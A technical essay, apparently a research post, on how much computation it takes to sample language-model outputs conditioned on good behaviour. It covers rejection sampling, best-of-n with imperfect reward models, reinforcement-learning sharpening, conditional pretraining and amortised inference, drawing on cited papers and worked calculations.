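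Developers can set the harder condition without meaning to. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a perfect score requires a correct answer to every question. They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer lost nine points, a correct answer earned one and "I don't know" earned zero, the tilted distribution at β = 1 would give a false decryption only about 1.2% of the time, and it would not have to break any cipher.

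Requiring an assistant to be both harmless and useful combines the two types of condition. On a difficult request, the hardness comes mainly from requiring a useful answer.

The alignment textbook in Jermyn's prompt is harder to classify. Research is a computation that runs forwards, from what researchers know to what they discover, so a network that predicted their work step by step would not have to invert anything. It might need as much computation as the research itself, which could be a lot. But in the prompt, proof checkers and independent readers have also confirmed the book. If most attempts to write such a book would fail, the model has to find one of the rare lines of research that succeed, and no theorem guarantees a faster way to do this than trying many of them.

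### Natural conditions and demanding tasks

One reason to think conditioning is easy in natural cases is that approximate methods succeed on images. Ordinary requests to a language model may have the same helpful structure. For example, someone who wants a more cheerful version of a letter supplies the letter, which narrows the answer to a small region of possible texts. Cryptographers also have to design one-way functions carefully, and many of their designs fail, which suggests that functions this hard to invert seldom arise by accident.

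The argument that typical cases are hard is strongest for demanding tasks. Constant-depth circuits appear to be enough to compute one-way functions, so a function can be hard to invert even if computing it is short and simple. People also most want advanced AI's help with problems where nobody has a rough idea of the answer, and a rough idea is what makes the imaging problems easy. But the cryptographic theorems prove only that some tasks of this type are hard, not that finding a sound alignment method or a proof that someone needs is one of them.

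For tone, format and refusal, the benign view is more convincing. For demanding tasks, better evidence could come from experiments where samples from the correct distribution are available. Whenever a base model generates a text x with some feature y, such as its final paragraph, x is an exact sample from the model conditioned on y. A developer can hide x, give y to an approximate sampler, and test whether a classifier can distinguish the sampler's texts from the originals. If the sampler needed only modest computation to keep them indistinguishable as the texts grew longer and the features more demanding, that would support the benign view. If each added requirement doubled the computation needed, that would support the opposing view.

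Such an experiment covers only conditions that the base model's outputs sometimes satisfy without conditioning. "Contains a correct solution to the alignment problem" may not be one of them, and a sampler that passed every test on common conditions could still fail on that one.

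## How does the cost depend on how rare good behaviour is?

Sampling from a conditioned model can be hard only when good outputs are rare. If a program can quickly test an output for property E, rejection sampling takes 1/P(E) draws on average, for any model and property. It therefore runs in polynomial time whenever P(E) is at least an inverse polynomial in the length of the text.

In the SAT construction, for example, sampling becomes easy if the final check has a 1% error rate, because P(E) then can't fall below 1%. However, conditioning on a rare event is not always hard, since conditioning on an improbable prompt takes no extra work.

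The expected number of draws depends on P(E) for the current prompt. Suppose an assistant always answers 99 out of every 100 prompts well, and answers the remaining one well once in a million attempts. Its outputs are good 99% of the time, but rejection sampling needs about 10,000 draws per prompt on average, because the hard prompt takes about a million. An attacker can look for such prompts. Under the conditions of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, some prompts make bad behaviour very likely. A rejection sampler with a perfect test is still safe on those prompts, but it may be extremely slow.

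### Conditioning one token at a time

The next-token formula uses continuation probabilities, which are #P-hard to compute, but a sampler can draw each token from the correct distribution without knowing them. After writing the prefix u, the sampler has the base model complete the text and tests the result for E. If the text passes, the sampler keeps only the first new token. Otherwise, it tries again from u. A trial starts with token a and passes with probability P(a|u)P(E|ua), and the overall chance of passing is P(E|u). The sampler therefore keeps a with probability P(a|u)P(E|ua)/P(E|u), as the formula requires.

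From a given prefix u, this takes 1/P(E|u) completions on average. That can be a huge number, but the sampler seldom writes prefixes for which it is. The prefixes it reaches after a fixed number of tokens follow the conditioned distribution, which gives u the probability P(u|E) = P(u)P(E|u)/P(E). The average number of completions for the next token is then

Σ P(u|E) · 1/P(E|u) = Σ P(u)/P(E) ≤ 1/P(E)

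where the sums run over prefixes that can still lead to a good output. The factor P(E|u) cancels, and the inequality holds because the base probabilities of these prefixes add up to at most one.

In the earlier example, outputs that start with A are good 90% of the time, outputs that start with B are good 10% of the time, and P(E) is 0.5. Choosing the first token takes two completions on average. Choosing the second takes about 1.1 after A and ten after B. Since the conditioned model starts with A 90% of the time, the average for the second token is 0.9 × 1/0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which again equals 1/P(E).

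A text of n tokens therefore takes at most n/P(E) completions on average. Rejection sampling of whole outputs takes only 1/P(E), because the first completion that passes is a correct sample. Sampling token by token is useful when the model cannot write the whole text at once, for example because an agent's actions alternate with other people's replies. The bound can fail in that case, because the other people's replies are not conditioned on E. For example, if half of all replies leave a one-in-a-million chance of a good output and the other half guarantee a good output, P(E) is about 0.5, but the token after the reply takes about 500,000 completions on average instead of two.

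When the sampler writes the whole text itself, the formula for P(u|E) also limits how often it reaches a prefix from which good completions are rare. At any given point in the text, the chance that it has reached a prefix with a continuation probability of ε or less is at most ε/P(E). For example, if P(E) is 10%, the chance that it has reached a prefix from which only one completion in a million is good is at most 1 in 100,000. This limit doesn't apply to prefixes that somebody else writes. A user who supplies the opening words of the model's reply can choose a prefix that the conditioned model would almost never produce, and the sampler then has to generate as many completions as that prefix requires.

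### Long outputs make good behaviour rare

A model can behave well at almost every step and still rarely complete a whole task without a bad step. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of being good, independently of the others, P(E) is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Rejection sampling then needs about 23,000 full attempts on average. The table gives the average number of attempts for other lengths and reliabilities.

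| Chance that each step is good | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.7 | 23,000 | 4 × 10⁴³ |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 99.99% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |

If bad steps are ten times rarer, tasks can be about ten times as long for the same number of attempts. Abandoning each attempt at its first bad step also saves computation, because the average attempt in the 1,000-step example then lasts about 100 steps. A sampler that could recognise and redo each bad step would need only about 1,010 steps in total, which is why checking partial outputs is attractive.

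The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that half of all attempts contain no failures and the other half have a 2% failure rate at each step. On average, 99% of steps are still good, but at least half of all attempts succeed, so it takes at most two attempts on average to get a success. Real failures probably cluster to some extent, because a model that has misunderstood a task is likely to make related mistakes throughout.

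Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, measured how the number of operations in a problem affects the accuracy of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They invented four algebraic systems, including one based on encrypted navigation instructions, so that the models could not have seen the problems in training. As the number of operations N rose from two to five, accuracy fell roughly as pᴺ, where p is a constant. Independent errors would produce this pattern, though five operations is a short chain.

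Two measures of coverage can differ greatly when outputs are long. The usual measure compares the probabilities of whole outputs with and without conditioning, and it determines how many samples rejection sampling needs. The token-level measure is the largest factor by which conditioning raises the probability of any single next token. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that for outputs of H tokens, the whole-output measure can be 2ᴴ or more even when the token-level measure is no more than 2. In the 1,000-step example, counting each step as one token, the whole-output measure is about 23,000 and the token-level measure is about 1.01.

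### A lower bound for methods that only draw samples

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that, for some problems, no method that learns about the model only by drawing samples can use far fewer draws than rejection sampling.

In their framework, a learner wants to approximate the tilted distribution for a reward it does not know. It can ask for the reward of any response it has drawn, and rewards differ by at most R. It can draw responses from the base model or, in a more generous version, from any model of the form

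π_θ(y) ∝ P(y) exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β)

Here φ(y) is a list of d numerical features of the response y, θ is a list of weights that the learner chooses, and ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is the weighted sum of the features. Foster and colleagues measure computation by the number of draws and data by the number of reward queries.

With enough features, the learner provably must either query a constant fraction of all possible responses or make a number of draws that grows roughly like the smaller of the coverage and exp(R/β). The formal theorem has a smaller exponent, R/(2β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, it gives a lower bound of about 150 draws, ignoring a constant factor, whereas rejection sampling can need 22,000.

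In the hard case, a single hidden response earns a high reward and the base model almost never produces it. Drawing from π_θ helps only if θ already points almost exactly in the right direction, and finding that direction takes exponentially many attempts in d. The alternative is to draw from the base model until the response turns up, which takes a number of draws about equal to the coverage.

The difficulty is computational, since the learner doesn't need many rewards. An earlier algorithm, XPO, gets by with a number of reward queries that does not depend on coverage, but it has to solve an optimisation problem for which there was no known polynomial-time method. Foster and colleagues' own algorithm, SpannerSampling, also needs few reward queries, and its number of draws grows in proportion to coverage. It works in two phases:

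1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model and asks for their rewards only when the difference between their features is unlike those already collected. The number of reward queries stays small however many pairs it draws.
2. It estimates the reward from these data, uses rejection sampling to draw responses that the estimate favours, asks for their rewards and updates the estimate. Where the first phase supplied too little evidence, it ignores the estimate, which stops errors there from making rejection sampling slower.

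The resulting model still uses rejection sampling, so each response takes a number of draws roughly proportional to coverage. SpannerSampling therefore learns which responses to look for, but doesn't make them more likely to be drawn.

Foster and colleagues also argue that training alone cannot match this. Training-only methods such as XPO collect their data by sampling from models of the form π_θ. The proof encodes a logical formula in the features so that every π_θ nearly always gives a useless response unless θ represents an assignment that satisfies many of the formula's clauses. A training method would have to find such an assignment before it could learn anything, while SpannerSampling avoids the problem by filtering the base model's responses. But the theorem assumes the randomised exponential-time hypothesis, which has been refuted along with the ordinary version, so its conclusion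 now needs a proof from a weaker assumption.

The lower bound on draws needs no such assumption, but it covers only methods that draw whole responses. Foster and colleagues give a method that can restart the model in the middle of a text. The computation it needs depends on token-level coverage, provided that the next-token probabilities of the tilted distribution have the same simple form as π_θ.

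### Best-of-n sampling

Developers often use a simpler method called best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. If good outputs score 1, bad outputs score 0, and the sampler breaks ties at random, this is rejection sampling with a limit of n draws, except that it returns a bad output when all n are bad. The probability that all n are bad is (1 − P(E))ⁿ. If P(E) is 1%, this probability is 37% with a hundred draws and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand.

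Best-of-n keeps the model fairly close to the base, and a short calculation shows how close. Let F(x) be the chance that a random output from the base model scores lower than x, and suppose there are no ties. For best-of-n to return x, one of the draws must be x and the other n − 1 must score lower, so the method multiplies the probability of x by nF(x)ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the outputs that the method returns. For those outputs, F is the largest of n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its logarithm averages −1/n. Therefore

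KL(best-of-n ‖ P) = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

When outputs can tie, the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. If we attach a random tie-breaking number to each output, the formula is exact for the output and number together, and discarding the number cannot increase the divergence.

The divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is at most 3.6 nats for a hundred draws and 12.8 for a million. Staying this close to the original limits how much the sampling can help, because no output can become more than n times as likely as before. If good behaviour has a probability of one in a million, best-of-10,000 produces it at most 1% of the time.

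For graded scores, best-of-n does not generally sample from the tilted distribution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) describes a softer version that picks among the n draws with probability proportional to exp(r/β), and cites a proof that its KL error shrinks like 1/n. The error also depends on the coverage C. It is at most log(1 + (C − 1)/n), because the average of 1/x is at least one over the average of x. With a coverage of 22,000, this bound is 3.1 nats after a thousand draws and falls to 0.01 only after about 2.2 million.

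### More draws with an imperfect reward

Drawing more samples can make the result worse if the scores contain errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a reward model whose mean squared error is ε² on the base model's outputs. A large error on a rare kind of output can hardly affect this average. Suppose the reward model overrates one output in 2,500 by 0.5 and is accurate on the rest. Its mean squared error is then 0.5²/2,500 = 0.0001, so ε is only 0.01. A single draw will almost never be an overrated output, but 2,500 draws include at least one 63% of the time, and best-of-n may then choose it because of its inflated score.

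Huang and colleagues compare best-of-n with any target policy that earns a high true reward. For rewards between 0 and R, and ignoring constant factors, best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + ε√n

if n is large enough. C is here an average coverage, the mean factor by which the target policy raises the probabilities of its own outputs. The first term falls as n grows, because good outputs are more likely to appear among the draws. The second rises, because badly overrated outputs are more likely to appear too. They prove that both the rise with n and the resulting limit are real. In some cases, even with a favourable coverage and the best choice of n, best-of-n falls short by about ε^(2/3), where the best possible method would fall short by about ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001.

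Best-of-n does better when the true reward is yes or no, as in checking a mathematical answer. If the target is the base model conditioned on good behaviour E, the average coverage is 1/P(E). A well-chosen n then reduces the shortfall to about ε/√P(E), apart from a logarithmic factor, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. This is close to the best any method can guarantee, but when good behaviour is rare, the shortfall is small only if the reward model is very accurate. If one output in a million is good, the mean squared error has to be well below one in a million.

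Huang and colleagues tested best-of-8,192 sampling with the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the strongest raised it by 13.1%.

They also propose a method whose performance does not fall below a guaranteed level as the number of draws grows. It weights outputs by a linear function of the estimated reward, cut off at zero, rather than by an exponential one. This raises no output's probability by a factor much greater than R/β, which makes rejection sampling quick but also limits how strongly the method can favour good outputs. Suppose good outputs score 1, bad ones score 0, and one in a million is good. With β = 0.1, the linear weights need only about eleven draws, but they raise the probability of a good output only to eleven in a million. The exponential weights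 need about 22,000 draws and raise it to 2%.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen the base model?

Reinforcement learning can make good behaviour less rare, but it learns from the model's own samples. Researchers disagree about whether it can teach a model to solve problems the base model almost never solves. Most of the evidence comes from training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance of solving a problem in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

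Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success, because among 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems that one base model solved, 24 had at least one answer with correct reasoning.

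Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes existing solutions easier to sample and does not create new ones. They contrast it with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions. Distillation raised pass@k at every k they tested.

Their results also show how far training is from conditioning. A model conditioned on correct answers would solve on its first attempt every problem the base model ever solves, so its pass@1 would be at least as high as the base model's pass@256. All six training algorithms they compared gave a pass@1 more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Tilting towards correct answers cannot make any problem harder to solve, because it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). The fall in pass@256 must therefore come from training itself, which adjusts one shared set of weights using a few samples per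 problem.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation of this kind. Training typically draws eight answers per problem. If one is correct, p is probably around 1/8, and 256 attempts are almost certain to include a correct answer. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the model gives. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

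They also found that some problems with no correct answer in 256 base-model samples became solvable during training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolved. When they concentrated training on problems with few or no successes, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, pass@256 was within half a percentage point of the base model's. The experiment is better evidence that training can avoid losing solutions than that it finds many new ones.

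Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why a model often learns nothing from the hardest problems. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average and the update is zero. Cai and colleagues avoided this by adding a teacher model's solutions to twenty hard problems in each of three rounds. Average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models' with this method and 0.5 points lower with ordinary training. This result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, because the teacher supplies information that the base model's samples lack.

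A more recent result fits the pattern less neatly. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 training checkpoints. Its pass@1 on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret this as sharpening, partly because the model's internal representation of reasoning errors hardly changed. Sharpening in the sense of tilting would raise both numbers.

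The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A softmax gives every answer some probability, so a solution "absent" from the base model is just too rare to appear in the samples. Zero successes in 256 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Training that raises a success rate from 0.2% to 20% can be called sharpening, but it also reduces the average number of samples needed for one success from 500 to five.

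The experiment with invented algebra shows how such a change can happen without a single success on the full task. Wang and colleagues trained their models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Of the tasks that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight after training, with an average of about 60% among these. They attribute this to small improvements multiplying across steps. Raising the reliability of each step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing five steps from 0.24% to 17%, an increase of about seventy times.

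These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the much larger models that leading developers train. They do suggest that when good behaviour is rare because it takes many steps, training on the separate steps can make it common. But training has almost no successes to build on when good behaviour depends on one guess that is unlikely to be right, such as a guess at the prime factors of a large number.

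## Can training build the conditioned model in advance?

Rejection sampling repeats the search for every output. Amortised inference trains a network to produce conditioned samples directly, so the developer does the search only once, during training, and stores the result in the weights.

Training can build the conditioned model in advance if the condition never changes. Suppose a base model writes two random 1,024-bit primes and then their product, and a developer wants to condition it on one particular product. Someone has to factor that number, which may take enormous effort, but only once. A network that has memorised the two primes, about 2,000 bits, can then write the right answer every time. If each user supplies a different product, the network can't memorise the primes for every possible product, because there are about 10⁶¹⁰ of them. It would need a fast factoring method, which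 training can find only if one exists.

### What the weights cannot store

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove a general limit of this kind. They allow the weights to come from unlimited data and computation, or even from an oracle. They assume only that the number of weights grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the text, and that the network computes each next-token probability in polynomial time.

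One example is a distribution over strings that consist of a logical formula followed by one of its satisfying assignments. Such strings are quick to check, and all solutions of a given formula are equally likely, but predicting the first bit of the solution is hard. Given a formula φ with N solutions, we can build a new formula by putting a new variable z in front. The new formula is true when z is true and φ holds, and also when z and all the other variables are false. It has N + 1 solutions, and z is true in N of them, so the first bit should be 1 with probability N/(N + 1). This probability is 0 if φ has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has at least one. A network that predicted it to within 0.2 for every formula would therefore solve SAT.

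The theorem assumes that polynomial-size networks cannot solve SAT, even with ideal weights for each length of text. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, but if it were false, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

A table listing every possible text with its next-token probabilities would avoid the limit, but the number of entries would grow exponentially with the length of the text. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes this as a choice between superpolynomial time and superpolynomial space when the model is in use.

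A model that only has to score finished strings also avoids the limit, but there may be no fast way to sample from it. A base model combined with a predicate is one such model. Lin and colleagues trained models of this type on ordinary text, multiplying a base model's probability by a learned factor for the whole string, which gives a tilted distribution. These models predicted text slightly better than the base model alone in every setting the researchers tried, but such a small gain doesn't show that the theoretical limit matters much for everyday text.

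*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) adapts the theorem to conditioning. The base model can generate any 3-SAT formula, followed by a separator and any assignment. The predicate E accepts a string if the assignment makes the formula true. For the formula "(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)", it accepts 110 and rejects 010.

If a fast autoregressive model had exactly the same possible outputs as this conditioned model, we could use it to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. We would feed a formula to the model token by token and multiply the next-token probabilities. The product would be positive if the formula had a solution and zero otherwise, because the conditioned model never begins an output that it cannot complete correctly. So if P ≠ NP, no fast autoregressive model has the same possible outputs, let alone the same probabilities.

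The conclusion is trivial for a network that ends in a softmax, because fine-tuning never reduces an output's probability to zero. The proof matters for models that can block tokens outright. It shows that no fast blocking rule can always exclude the bad outputs while keeping all the good ones.

Both theorems concern only the worst case, so they leave room for a network that is accurate on nearly everything it writes.

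### Private memory and the order of writing

The cryptographic result about the pair (f(s), s), where f is a one-way function and s a random string, is harder to dismiss because it concerns typical outputs. Arnon and colleagues go further and characterise all the distributions that a fast left-to-right sampler can approximate. Their samplers take as input only the text so far and fresh random bits. Unlike the networks in Lin and colleagues' theorem, these samplers don't have to be able to compute the probability of the token they output.

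The characterisation compares two measures of a distribution's randomness. Its entropy is the number of random bits it actually contains. Its next-block pseudoentropy is the number it appears to contain to a fast observer who reads from left to right and judges how unpredictable each token is given the earlier ones. A fast sampler can approximate the distribution closely in KL divergence exactly when the pseudoentropy is not much larger than the entropy.

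A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast program can distinguish from fair coin tosses. If the seed has 100 bits and the output has 1,000, the output has at most 100 bits of entropy but appears to have 1,000. A sampler that tosses a coin for each bit has a KL error of at least 900 bits. For large enough generators, no fast left-to-right sampler does appreciably better, however developers train it.

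This is difficult to apply to real text. Showing that a conditioned model has a small gap between the two numbers would in effect require finding a good fast sampler for it, and showing that the gap is large would require proving that no such sampler exists.

An ordinary program has no trouble with the pseudorandom string, because it keeps the seed in memory while it writes. Arnon and colleagues measure what that memory is worth. If a sampler keeps k bits of private memory between tokens, a sampler without memory can imitate it, but its size grows by a factor of about 2ᵏ. The imitation works as follows:

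1. It runs the original sampler's first step many times and keeps the memory states from runs whose first token matches the actual text.
2. It draws from those states, runs the second step from each, and again keeps the states that led to the right token.
3. When it reaches the end of the text so far, it picks one of the surviving states and uses it to write the next token.

It repeats all of this for every token. Ten bits of memory multiply the work by about a thousand, which may be acceptable, but a hundred bits multiply it by about 10³⁰. Arnon and colleagues prove that the factor 2ᵏ is necessary only for methods that estimate the memory from independent samples. But for the pseudorandom generator, the alternative seems to be searching through all the seeds.

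Writing tokens in a different order can replace memory. A model that can insert tokens anywhere can write s first and then insert the bits of f(s) in front of it. This lets it sample the pair exactly and quickly, which no left-to-right model of polynomial size can do.

If some one-way functions are hard enough to invert, there are distributions that an ordinary program can sample quickly but an insertion model without memory cannot. The construction takes such a function f and an input s, and spreads s and f(s) over all the tokens so that any half of them reveals all of f(s) but none of s. Whatever order the model generates the tokens in, it has fixed f(s) by the halfway point without having fixed s, so it would have to invert f to finish.

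Insertion also doesn't help a user who has already fixed f(s) and wants a matching s. The model can write the pair easily only because it can choose s first. For conditioning, this is the more important limit, because the user has usually fixed the condition.

### Putting a quality label before the text

Conditional training puts the result of a test before the text that the test judges. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) automatically scored every sentence or line of their training data. They put a "good" token before each one that scored above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest, then trained the model to predict the labelled text in the usual way. The user can then condition the model on good text with an ordinary prompt, by starting the output with the "good" token.

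They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens for each of three aims: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following Python's official style guide. Conditional training reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten, both without a prompt and with prompts chosen to provoke it. The models did about as well on other tasks as models with ordinary pretraining.

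One of the alternatives tested against conditional training weights each segment's training loss by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score, which is the direct way to fit a tilted distribution to data. Another removes low-scoring documents, along with whatever else the model could have learned from them. For offensive language and code style, conditional training had the best combination of few undesirable outputs and closeness to GPT-3, used as a measure of general ability. For personal information, no alternative beat it on both measures. Conditional training also worked as well as or better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with the same kind of feedback, sometimes by a wide margin.

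These are small models by the standards of 2026, and the tests looked for surface features of text. A factor of ten is also far from a guarantee, because the label reduces the probability of bad text without making it zero.

The format resembles (f(s), s), with the label as f(s) and the text as s, so why doesn't it run into the same obstacle? The answer lies in how many labels there are and how common each is. Suppose label c has frequency p(c). Rejection sampling then takes 1/p(c) draws to find a text with that label. If labels arrive as often as they occur in the data, the average number of draws is

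Σ p(c) · 1/p(c) = the number of possible labels

With a one-bit label, the expected number of draws is two. If the developer always asks for "good" and a tenth of the data is good, it is ten. A sampler can also make these draws token by token, so there is no cryptographic reason a network of reasonable size could not learn the result.

A label of k bits takes 2ᵏ draws on average, the same factor as for removing k bits of private memory. A twenty-bit label needs about a million draws, and a hundred-bit label about 10³⁰. Whether a faster method exists depends on the label. If the label is the first hundred bits of the text, the model can simply continue from it. If it is the value of a one-way function, no fast method exists, and no amount of labelled data lets a network learn one. A label such as "a proof of the following statement that the checker accepts" contains as much detail as the statement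 does, and may or may not allow a fast method.

Rare labels give the model few examples to learn from. At twenty tokens per sentence, a training set of 3.32 billion tokens contains about 166 million sentences. If one sentence in a million has the desired property, the set contains only about 166 examples of it. Conditional training can avoid the search for good outputs only if people have already written them.

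Labelling each segment separately also makes the condition weaker than it looks. If a developer inserted "good" before every sentence, the model would make each sentence good given the ones before it. Unlike a model conditioned on the whole text being good, it would not avoid an opening that makes later good sentences rare.

### Training towards a known weight

When the data contains too few good examples, the developer can still calculate how probable each output should be, up to a constant factor. The weight for an output x is P(x) if x has the desired property and zero otherwise. For a graded condition, it is P(x) times some other factor. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) trains a language model to match such weights using generative flow networks (GFlowNets).

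Let q be the model in training and R(x) the weight of a complete text x. The aim is for q to produce each text with probability proportional to R. Compare stopping after the text u with adding some more tokens v and stopping then. If q has the right proportions,

R(u) · q(v|u) · q(stop|uv) = R(uv) · q(stop|u)

For example, if u has weight 2 and u with one more word has weight 6, the model must be three times as likely to add that word and then stop as to stop immediately. Training squares the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, sums the squares over all the stopping points in a text, and adjusts the network to reduce the sum. The total chance of a good output, P(E), cancels, so training doesn't require computing it.

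The equation must hold for every text, so the developer can train on texts from any source that could produce all of them. Hu and colleagues mix the model's current outputs, outputs from a more random version of it, and stored outputs from earlier in training. Reinforcement learning that only maximises reward has a different aim. To show this, they asked a language model with 6 billion parameters for a random whole number from 0 to 100. The original model produced some numbers much more often than others. Rewarding all valid numbers equally taught it to write valid numbers but left this imbalance in place, because no valid number earned more reward than another. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence from the uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

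That test is easy in an important respect, because every valid number turns up often enough to learn from. If the model never samples a good output during training, the loss on the texts it does sample can be near zero even though the model misses the good outputs entirely. The method also needs positive weights, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A developer who wants a strict condition must therefore give bad outputs a small factor instead of zero, and that factor has to be much smaller than P(E). If one output in a million is good and the factor for bad ones is also one in a million, half of a perfectly trained model's outputs are bad.

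*Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same idea to image generators and robot controllers that produce an output in one or a few steps. The method computes a small movement for each sample, combining a pull towards the original distribution, a pull towards higher reward and a push away from other samples. It then trains the network to produce the moved sample directly. In a two-dimensional test where the correct tilted distribution is known, the method came closer to that distribution than the two alternatives tested. On 56 robot-control tasks, it had the best average performance of the methods compared. These results support amortisation where a small movement can improve a sample, as it can for pixels and motor commands. The method does not carry over directly to text, which consists of discrete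 tokens.

### A trained proposal with a final check

Training doesn't have to match the conditioned distribution exactly if the developer checks the outputs afterward. In Kim and colleagues' GUARD method, the developer trains a model Q to approximate P(·|E), then draws from Q until an output passes the test for E. If the test is correct, the final output always satisfies E, and training only has to keep the number of draws small.

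One number controls both how short the search is and how close the result comes to the target. Let Q(E) be the chance that an output of Q passes. The filtered model gives a good output x the probability Q(x|E) = Q(x)/Q(E), so

P(x|E)/Q(x) = P(x|E)/Q(x|E) · 1/Q(E)

Taking logarithms and averaging over the conditioned distribution gives

KL(P(·|E) ‖ Q) = KL(P(·|E) ‖ Q(·|E)) + log(1/Q(E))

The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after filtering, and the second is the logarithm of the average number of draws. Neither can be negative, so if training brings the left side down to 1 nat, the sampler needs at most 2.7 draws on average and its remaining distortion is at most 1 nat.

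To reduce this divergence, Kim and colleagues draw outputs from the current Q, discard those that fail, and reinforce each of the rest in proportion to P(x)/Q(x). This ratio corrects for outputs that Q already produces too often. As Q improves, more of its outputs pass, so training speeds up. To avoid a slow start, they first fine-tune Q on passing outputs that the base model produces when prompted for the property.

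The first test used 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and required each text to contain the string "amazing". Only 0.23% of the base model's outputs did, so rejection sampling needed an average of about 435 draws to produce one acceptable text. After training, 41.6% did, and the average fell to 2.4 draws. In the second test, GPT-2 had to continue a story with a negative opening and give it a very positive last sentence. Training raised the share of acceptable outputs from 0.5% to 30.6%. In both tests, the trained model's outputs stayed close to the conditioned distribution after filtering.

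Prompting alone also raised the share of acceptable outputs, which makes it a good way to start the training, but it is a poor substitute for training because it distorted the distribution much more. When the prompt asked for "amazing", the word usually came near the beginning, whereas in the conditioned distribution it was spread fairly evenly over the text. On a standard measure of how many five-token phrases the outputs share, prompted texts scored 0.156, compared with 0.040 for the trained model's texts and 0.032 for true conditioned samples.

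Training in the first experiment used 800,000 samples, and the trained model saves about 432 draws per output. Counting only draws, amortisation therefore gives a net saving after about 1,850 outputs, which a popular service would exceed within seconds.

But training still has to find some good outputs before it can reinforce them. At a success rate of 0.23%, 800,000 draws from the base model contain about 1,840 good outputs. When good outputs are far rarer, training avoids repeated searches but doesn't make the first search any easier.

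### What scratch space changes

The theorems about left-to-right models assume that the model's only memory is the visible text. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can remove that reasoning from the final text. This gives the model a private memory the size of its scratch space.

A variant of the 3-SAT example shows how much this can help. Suppose the base model writes 100 random clauses, each with three variables, and then a random assignment. The assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8 and all 100 with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, so rejection sampling takes about 630,000 draws. With scratch space, a model can choose the assignment first, write 100 random clauses that the assignment satisfies, and then write the assignment. Every valid combination of clauses and assignment is equally likely, so this is exactly the conditioned distribution,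 and the model produces it in a single pass.

Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text before the visible text lets a fast model have any set in NP as its set of possible outputs. This includes the set of all satisfiable formulas, which no fast program can recognise if P ≠ NP. Hidden text after the visible text adds nothing, because a model can stop before writing it. A model can likewise write s in its scratch space, compute f(s), and then write the pair in either order. So Kim and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a reasoning model that matches a conditioned distribution exactly.

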